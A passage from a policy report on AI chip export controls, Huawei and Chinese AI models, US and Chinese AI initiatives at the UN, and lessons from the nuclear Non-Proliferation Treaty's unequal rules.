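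Buying chips gives a country more control over its data and over who uses the chips. But the buyer must find enough work for them before they become outdated, and must pay for power, cooling and skilled staff. Cassava's executives say offering prices African customers can afford matters more than reaching a particular number of chips.

Public institutions can spread these costs by sharing computers. RNP's *Mais GPUs mais ciencia*, a presentation by Brazil's research network, describes a system in which national supercomputers train large models, university centres handle medium-sized ones, and a shared cloud serves small projects. In Africa, the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged for some of its grantees, who work in eight countries, to use Cassava's computers. One of those countries is Zimbabwe, which can hardly import AI chips itself. Renting a few in Cape Town is much easier, because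 BIS restricts only large rentals to Zimbabwean companies.

### Huawei as a supplier

A government that distrusts Washington could try to buy Huawei's AI chips, called Ascend. There are three obstacles: American law, scarcity and performance.

On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. BIS presumes that Huawei designed them with American software, or had them made with American equipment, without the licence required under the foreign direct product rule. American law forbids anyone to buy, move, install or use a product knowing that its production broke the export rules. By this reasoning, a Brazilian laboratory could break American law by using one of these chips in Brazil.

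BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It soon removed those words from its announcement, but in the guidance itself it still warned of possible criminal and administrative penalties. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone helping to carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries therefore faces a legal risk whichever country's rules it follows.

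Malaysia soon showed how sensitive such a purchase could be. On 19 May 2025, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would deploy Huawei's AI servers nationally, using 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. The government withdrew her remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. Malaysia did not attribute the withdrawal to American pressure, though a senior White House official had already drawn attention to the announcement.

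Even a buyer willing to take the legal risk may struggle to get many Huawei chips. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Bloomberg reported a month later that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand its older 910B chips, in the low thousands. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so it has little capacity for large exports.

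Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Its September 2025 roadmap lists the Ascend 950PR, planned for early 2026, at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That equals a TPP of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100 and less than a quarter of the B200's. Huawei makes up for this by linking many more chips together, which uses more electricity.

Brazil's tender, for example, limits the entire supercomputer to 3 megawatts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that an Nvidia GB200 rack uses about 145 kilowatts and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system about 560. Within the limit, Brazil could run twenty of the Nvidia racks or five of the Huawei systems. Without Nvidia's shortcut, the Nvidia machine would reach 3,600 petaflops and the Huawei one about 1,500. Later Huawei systems may be more efficient, but the current one would be particularly impractical for countries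 whose main problem is electricity.

Chinese cloud services are easier to get. Huawei has data centres in several African and Latin American countries, and the Carnegie Endowment cites estimates that Chinese digital products can cost 30% to 40% less than foreign competitors'. That makes Chinese services attractive for storing records or running government websites. Large-scale AI is harder for Chinese companies to supply, because the American controls on Nvidia's chips also apply to their operations abroad, and Huawei has few chips of its own to spare.

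### Chinese models on American chips

China is a far stronger competitor in AI models. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers without asking the developer, and outside companies can adapt them to local languages. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many of those users, though, relied on a service in China rather than running the model themselves.

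Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, found in late 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of open-model downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and its estimate is rough, but a free product is likely to do well where few people can pay for a subscription.

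Anyone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can run it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights need the memory of at least five H200 chips, and a server usually has eight. A ministry could easily afford such a server, but it would be far beyond the means of most Zindi members. Smaller versions can run on a good laptop but give weaker results.

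A country can also combine suppliers. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* announces that the company offers Nvidia's own open models from its African data centres. The same hardware could run a Chinese model. A government that chooses DeepSeek therefore still depends on American chips, but not on American AI companies, and Washington cannot switch off a copy that is already on a Kenyan server.

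### What an alternative is worth

A second supplier changes what the first can ask for. A buyer will accept American conditions only if the chips are still worth more to it, after the cost of meeting those conditions, than its best alternative:

value of the American offer − cost of the conditions ≥ value of the best alternative

If a government values an American cluster at 100 and the best Chinese alternative at 20, it should accept any American conditions whose drawbacks it puts at less than 80, perhaps including the removal of its Huawei equipment. If Huawei's offer improved to 70, that limit would fall to 30, and the government would turn to China if Washington demanded more. The guidance on Ascend chips allows Washington to demand more because it makes Huawei's chips legally risky and therefore a worse alternative.

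The gap between American and Chinese suppliers is widest for large training clusters, which is why G42 and Humain gave up so much to get them. It is much narrower for ordinary cloud services, and a free Chinese model may be good enough for many uses. The US government therefore has far more influence over a government that wants to train a leading model than over one that wants a chatbot for its tax office.

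Some governments improve their position by keeping several suppliers. Egypt works with Nvidia and Cassava as well as Huawei (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). If one of them withdrew or raised its price, Egypt would already have a relationship with another. Brazil's project with Huawei could serve the same purpose, even if the machine is less powerful than Nvidia's. But BIS can consider a country's ties with Huawei when it decides on licences, so keeping Huawei as a backup may make it harder to keep buying from Nvidia.

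Governments can also wait. A government that has no data centre ready, or no electricity for one, loses little by refusing American conditions this year. Washington can offer it little except money, which the new American export packages may provide. Governments that have finished data centres but no chips to put in them are the most exposed to American pressure.

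## Rival US and Chinese initiatives on AI at the United Nations

Governments without data centres have little to offer in talks about chips, but their votes in the UN General Assembly count as much as those of the United States and China, and both powers have sought developing countries' support there. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution on AI in March and a Chinese-sponsored one in July, both without a vote. In 2026 the United States was voting almost alone against the UN's work on AI, and China was founding an international organisation of its own.

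### The two resolutions of 2024

The American text is UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China's is resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use and develop AI itself. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI.

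| Subject | 78/265, led by the US | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Testing before release, reporting of flaws and incidents, labels for AI-generated content | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", with few specific measures |
| Capacity-building | One aim among several | The main subject, including training, joint laboratories and a UN report on developing countries' difficulties |
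| Access to technology | Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", and help with using "data and compute resources" | Technology transfer on the same terms, and "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI |
| Discrimination | AI systems that treat people unfairly | The same, plus a "non-discriminatory business environment" |

Only the American text mentions compute. The Chinese text calls for wider access to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills". Neither mentions chips or export controls. The phrase "mutually agreed terms" also lets the owner of a technology set a price or refuse to share it. If BIS denied an Indonesian company a licence, the company therefore could not claim that the United States had broken a promise in either text.

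China's demand for a "non-discriminatory business environment" comes closest to the dispute over chips, because it concerns the treatment of companies and, by implication, countries. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. He was objecting to proposed American limits on investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, not to restrictions on developing countries.

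The United States got the Assembly to endorse detailed language on safety and human rights. One paragraph of its resolution asks governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), President Biden's adviser singled out the human rights language as critical but also stressed that the text addressed many developing countries' priorities. China's resolution reaffirmed the American one in July 2024.

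### Why neither text went to a vote

Both sponsors settled most objections before adoption. American diplomats negotiated for nearly four months and consulted more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China held four rounds of consultations, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Each power co-sponsored the other's text. Either would have lost goodwill and gained very little by opposing non-binding help for poor countries. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic".

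The first lists of sponsors show some political leanings. The American draft began with 55 sponsors, including most of Western Europe, Japan, Kenya and South Africa. The draft that China submitted to the UN General Assembly had 28, including Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both lists. Of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, Brazil and Singapore started on the American list, Indonesia started on the Chinese one, and Malaysia and Thailand were on neither. India backed the American draft in the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

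These differences had mostly disappeared by the time of adoption. The American text had 123 co-sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 70 countries must have co-sponsored both. Most governments evidently saw no need to choose between American safety standards and Chinese promises of development.

### The UN panel and the American vote against it

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. It called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, and the UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments, companies and civil society discuss policy, but neither body can make binding rules.

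By then Donald Trump was president, and he wanted much less from the UN than Biden had. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

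American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, according to Newsday. Most of these allies had voted against China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2024, so this vote does not show that they agreed with Beijing about technology controls. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because the expert nominated by Russia had close ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

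Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the name the bloc uses when China joins its statements. It regretted the call for a vote and asked for "fair inclusion of developing countries" in global AI governance. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### What developing countries asked for

Leaders of the Group of 77 made a sharper complaint at their summit in Havana in September 2023. They rejected technological monopolies and said that countries dominant in information technology should not use it to suppress others' development. The objection to chip controls is much the same, although the declaration dealt with science and technology in general.

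The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia and the UAE, issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and said every country had a right to build its own AI capabilities. BRICS members apply that principle differently. The UAE had just agreed to bring its security rules closer to Washington's in return for chips, and India joined the American-led Pax Silica group in February 2026.

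India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in its series to be held in a developing country. Almost ninety countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration promoted wider access to basic AI resources through a voluntary charter, which did not require anyone to supply chips. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

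One panel there discussed sharing computing power and data. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson, a participant, argued that universal agreement on AI was out of reach but smaller coalitions could still cooperate. Countries with few resources might, for example, pool their compute.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The United States took part at working level. Its representative talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

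The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it does not measure opinion in the Global South alone. A government can also put skills and data centres first without opposing safety rules. Still, the ranking suggests that a proposal dealing only with AI's dangers would leave out what governments say they want most.

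The South Centre, a research organisation run by the governments of developing countries, makes the same point on their behalf in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" and warns against leaving its governance to "a handful of large economies". That description fits China as well as the United States. The UN panel's first report found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

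In Geneva, requests concerning compute were mainly for investment. The co-chairs' summary, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists computing power among the things many countries lack, along with connectivity, data and skills. It includes a request for "access to relevant technologies and resources" but does not mention American licences. The African Union's AI strategy also describes compute as one shortage among several.

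Two networks of campaign groups from the developing world went further. CADE reports that they proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would share public computing power among research centres. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that the networks also denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy. That criticism is broader than an objection to chip controls, and the networks don't speak for governments.

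### What they have been offered

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund for AI in developing countries and told the New Delhi summit that it should raise $3 billion. At the $60,000 per chip implied by Cassava's first African plan, $3 billion would pay for 50,000 chips and their supporting infrastructure. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single middle-tier country roughly the same number of H100s. But the $3 billion was a target, and other work also needs money. Delegates in Geneva called for more investment, but a co-chairs' summary cannot commit anyone to provide it.

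China has mostly offered training. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the Group of 77's 134 members, that would be about 37 places each. Global Times reports that a China-ASEAN academy will also offer 100 full scholarships to Southeast Asian students in 2027. Such courses could ease the skills shortage that African governments mention. But they would not provide equipment for data centres, and China has few advanced AI chips to spare.

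Recent American money has gone towards securing supply chains. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each, to build a system for certifying and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals. The system will begin with a trial in Panama's ports. Reliable shipping records could make it easier to sell chips to places that Washington distrusts, but the programme does not buy computing power for anyone.

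### China's plans and its new organisation

China set out its programme in a series of plans. It presented one on capacity-building in September 2024, when it and Zambia hosted the *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* (UN Web TV). A plan for global AI governance followed in July 2025. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) mentions two more, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics. The cooperation and development plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

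China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and invited other countries to help shape the rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres watching. Eight more, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

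The World AI Cooperation Organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts these aims with an American approach based on export controls. Members may well gain training and a say in writing standards, but China has not announced that they will get chips.

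The 37 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. Countries can join without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan signed in July, a few weeks after joining Pax Silica. Brazil is a founding member, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and had been an early sponsor of the American resolution. Brazil and Indonesia signed four months before BIS required licences for chips sent to them, so they cannot have joined in protest at that rule.

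### Does China speak for developing countries?

An Asian diplomat told Reuters, in remarks quoted by The Next Web, that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". That portrayal has some basis. China's 2024 resolution drew more than 140 sponsors, the Group of 77 makes joint statements with it, and its free AI models are useful to people who cannot afford American subscriptions.

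Countries that support China on capacity-building do not always support its complaints about American controls. In 2024, for example, Brazil, Singapore, the UAE and India declined to endorse China's accusation of undue restrictions. China also wants advanced chips for its own companies, which compete with everyone else for a limited supply.

The same difference appeared in November 2026, after BIS issued its rule on remote access. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion and extraterritorial application of the law" (translated from Veja's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos*). He also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests. Ministers in the five newly licensed countries, who were trying to keep their supply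 of chips, were much more restrained than China, which was defending its companies' right to rent them. Veja noted that quick retaliation could have disrupted a meeting between Trump and Xi due within days.

### China's controls on rare earths

China's own export controls also hurt third countries. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for, among other things, the strong magnets in electric motors. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to buyers in every country, and within weeks Ford in Chicago, Suzuki in Japan and several European parts makers had to interrupt production.

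In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to sell certain products to one another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. China also planned to review case by case any exports for making the most advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses. It justified the rules on grounds of national security, an argument it criticises when the United States uses it.

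China can say in its defence that the April controls treated all destinations alike and that it was responding to American pressure. Under such rules, officials can still approve one country's orders faster than another's. The World Trade Organization had already ruled in 2014 that China's earlier quotas on rare-earth exports broke trade rules, and China abolished them the next year.

After Trump and Xi met in late October 2025, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, before the 0.1% rule had taken effect, but kept the April rules. A week after the suspension was due to end, Veja still described the US-China trade truce as in force.

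Third countries responded to China's rare-earth controls much as they had to the American controls. The European Union and Japan protested and began working with other rich countries on alternative supplies. India, whose carmakers were short of magnets, sought assurances from Beijing in August 2025 and then approved about 73 billion rupees to make magnets at home. Most developing countries said little in public, perhaps because they make few electric motors or did not want to offend a major lender and trading partner. The Group of 77, which in Havana had condemned technological monopolies, is not known to have protested as a group.

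### The Security Council in September 2026

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose binding obligations, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. On 23 September 2026, France convened a Council session on the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

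Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. France wanted an international framework, and Britain said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

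Kratsios opposed any "global regulatory scheme" and thought the UN should help countries share good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Fu Cong called for closer international cooperation but wanted governments to give development and security equal importance. That wording is likely to appeal to governments that put capacity-building first, and it does not commit China to any limit on its own computing power.

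Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the United States and China had also held direct talks on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such a system could reduce the risk of a crisis without requiring all 193 UN member states to agree. But the other 191 would have no part in running it, even if the incident began in one of their data centres.

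## Why unequal nonproliferation rules are still obeyed

A rule can openly favour a few powerful states and still last for decades. The best-studied example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others from acquiring them. Governments were already calling it discriminatory in the 1960s, yet almost every country has joined it and few members have broken it.

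### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China met this condition, and no other country can now qualify.

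| Article | Main duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | All other members |
| III | To accept inspections of all peaceful nuclear activities | All other members |
| III | To export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under inspection | All members |
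| IV | To respect every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and to share the technology | All members, especially those with technology to share |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | All members, but in practice mainly the five |

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals and gained some protection against new nuclear rivals. The other members gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and were promised peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament.

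The treaty is much more precise about inspections than about disarmament. The original non-nuclear members had 180 days to begin negotiating an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, and another eighteen months to bring it into force. Article VI sets no date for disarmament, and no agency monitors progress towards it. Any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so the other members cannot tighten these terms on their own.

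Members first accepted the treaty for only 25 years. At a conference in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost their strongest bargaining tool, the threat not to renew. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of the conference, argues that American diplomats got this result by outmanoeuvring a large majority of the world's states. In return, Arab governments won a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East, including Israel, to join the treaty. Members therefore consented to the permanent treaty, but under considerable pressure.

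### How well members have kept the treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, although dozens have the money and skills to build them.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the treaty's membership as 191 countries. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. The first three have nuclear weapons, but they did not break the treaty by building them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and then joined in 1991.

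North Korea is the only member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to have announced its withdrawal, in January 2003, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Members have never agreed on whether it left legally, and the count of 191 members still includes it.

CSIS names five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that secretly pursued nuclear weapons in violation of it: Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea. They make up less than 3% of the membership. Inspectors missed some of this work for years. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had a bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for one weapon. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while it was in the treaty and under inspection.

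A country with no interest in the bomb can join the treaty, accept inspections and comply without changing its plans, so a low rate of cheating does not prove that the treaty prevents cheating.

### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, Argentina's diplomats called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". India's Jaswant Singh, soon to become foreign minister, defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The title compares the treaty to apartheid in South Africa, where people's rights depended on a racial category they could not leave.

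The complaint also came from people who wanted the treaty to survive. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, wrote that nonproliferation had little hope in a world structured by "the rules of nuclear apartheid". The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that non-nuclear states could tolerate the inequality while it seemed temporary, but that once disarmament stalled, they came to see the treaty as a way to manage the existing order in the interests of the five recognized nuclear powers.

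Tannenwald finds unequal treatment in several parts of the system. Nuclear weapons protect the five recognized nuclear powers and their allies, while most other countries have to rely on law and moral norms. Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear members and voluntary for the five. The right to peaceful nuclear technology has also narrowed in practice, because Washington now discourages more countries from enriching uranium, a process that can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

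The UAE promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium, in return for civilian nuclear cooperation. South Korea, though a close US ally, resisted similar limits, partly because it felt it was treated worse than Japan, which the United States allowed to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel.

Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* replies that fairness is the wrong test for weapons that could destroy civilisation. On this view, an unequal arrangement that prevents nuclear war is better than an equal one that makes it more likely, because everyone would be in greater danger if more countries had the bomb.

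This is a strong argument against letting more countries have nuclear weapons, but it does not justify the five keeping theirs forever. The essay leaves open whether anyone should have such weapons. It also warns that governments may complain about unfairness to excuse their own nuclear ambitions. Some may, but Tannenwald points out that many governments with no such ambitions make the same complaint.

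### An interest in the neighbours' restraint

A government can resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers and still want the treaty, because it may fear a neighbour's bomb more than theirs. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Each side does better by arming whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither arms than if both do.

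Suppose each of two rival countries rates being the only one with the bomb at 4, neither having it at 3, both having it at 2, and being the only one without it at 1. Arming raises a country's score from 3 to 4 if its rival stays unarmed, and from 1 to 2 if the rival arms. Both therefore arm and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had armed.

Inspections can change this choice. If the rival would discover a secret programme in time to build its own bomb, a country that armed could expect a score of 2 rather than 4. It would then do better to remain unarmed and keep its score of 3, provided it trusted the inspectors to detect a secret programme by its rival too.

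Argentina and Brazil fit this account well. The two rivals each had a nuclear programme outside full international inspection, and both had rejected the treaty as discriminatory. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and they joined the treaty later in the decade. They could accept its restrictions while still considering it unfair.

### Pressure from the superpowers

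Some governments would have wanted nuclear weapons even if their neighbours had none. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to explain how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could still work. In their model, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and the superpowers coerce the rest. Willing compliance and coercion depend on each other, because willing states might reconsider if others could cheat, and the superpowers could not police dozens of unwilling states.

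The Soviet Union and the United States had to cooperate to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Otherwise, one might have let an ally acquire them while the other restrained its own allies. Coe and Vaynman traced how the two countries worked together to negotiate and enforce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested their model of this cooperation on data about how both reacted when states failed to join or comply. They concluded that the system had substantially reduced proliferation.

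*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017) collects responses to Coe and Vaynman from historians and political scientists. Leopoldo Nuti doubted their claim that trouble with newly nuclear allies, such as France and China, had caused the superpowers to cooperate. He gave more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the danger each superpower faced once the other could destroy it. Julia Macdonald found the model convincing but asked what would happen if the United States stopped enforcing the rules, or if China did not want to help.

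Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible. Sanctions in that period have rarely stopped a programme already under way. Miller used data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes.

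Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed would hide this success. For example, ten governments might consider building a bomb. Eight rely on American trade or protection and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other two go ahead even after Washington sanctions them. The record would show that sanctions failed both times they were imposed, although the threat of them had deterred eight of the ten governments.

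According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, the only countries in his research that started a nuclear weapons programme after 1980 were Iran and Iraq, which depended little on the United States. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum that reviews historical research, argued that he neglected the Soviet role and gave too little attention to limits on supply, including those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

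Fear of sanctions leads a government to comply only if it expects better treatment in return. CNAS (2019) warned that Washington had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes, which gave other governments less reason to limit theirs.

### Allies, trade and leaders at home

A country under American protection has less need for its own nuclear weapons and more to lose by building them. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium. The United States threatened the wider relationship between the two countries, and South Korea gave up the purchase. The alliance both reassured South Korea and gave the United States leverage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

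In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compared the domestic politics of nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East, including Japan, Taiwan, Egypt, Iraq and North Korea. Leaders who relied on exports, foreign investment and economic growth to stay in power tended to avoid nuclear weapons, because pursuing them would have frightened investors and angered trading partners. Leaders whose power rested on self-sufficiency, the military or hostility to the outside world had less to lose by pursuing them.

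This finding fits Miller's, because a leader who needs foreign trade is also easy to threaten with sanctions. Solingen gives the treaty a smaller role, and CSIS counts her among the scholars who doubt that it did much to stop proliferation. A government that wanted foreign investment might have avoided nuclear weapons even without signing the treaty.

### Norms and fairness

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) examined cases that security threats do not easily explain. Egypt joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 although it suspected that Israel had the bomb, and Japan did not build nuclear weapons even though nearby China had them. From these cases and those of Libya, Sweden and West Germany, Rublee argued that the treaty had helped change how leaders thought about nuclear weapons.

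Rublee distinguished governments that came to believe nuclear weapons were wrong or useless, governments that only wanted the approval of others, and governments that imitated a country they admired. The first kind is likely to keep the rule even when nobody is watching. In Ian Hurd's terms, it complies from conviction rather than fear or self-interest. Researchers have trouble telling these motives apart because leaders rarely have a reason to admit that they obeyed only to look respectable.

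Conviction of this kind can depend on fairness. In an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), a review of how well states keep their nuclear commitments, Harald Müller wrote that members need to feel that the balance among nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses is fair. He drew on fields such as psychology and experimental economics. In one experiment, one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Many people refuse a small share, even though accepting it would leave them richer.

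A government that refused an unfair treaty could leave its own citizens living beside a nuclear-armed rival. Tannenwald's evidence, which comes mostly from diplomatic disputes, shows that governments care about unfairness and bargain over it, but not that unfairness has led any of them to build a bomb.

### How much the treaty itself has changed

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found thirteen earlier statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect on proliferation. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Countries choose whether to join, so in all thirteen studies the members may have been less interested in the bomb to begin with.

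Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by matching. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar countries that had not joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

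Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty probably restrained some countries, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The rival explanations are compatible. A country like South Korea could want its neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, rely on American protection, fear American sanctions and need foreign trade, all at once. It did not have to consider the treaty fair to comply, and it would still have had reasons to comply if one of those reasons had disappeared.

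### Where resentment has had a cost

After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a separate, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, which helps them look for hidden facilities as well as check declared ones. CSIS counted 133 countries that had concluded one by 2021, which left dozens of members under the older, weaker system.

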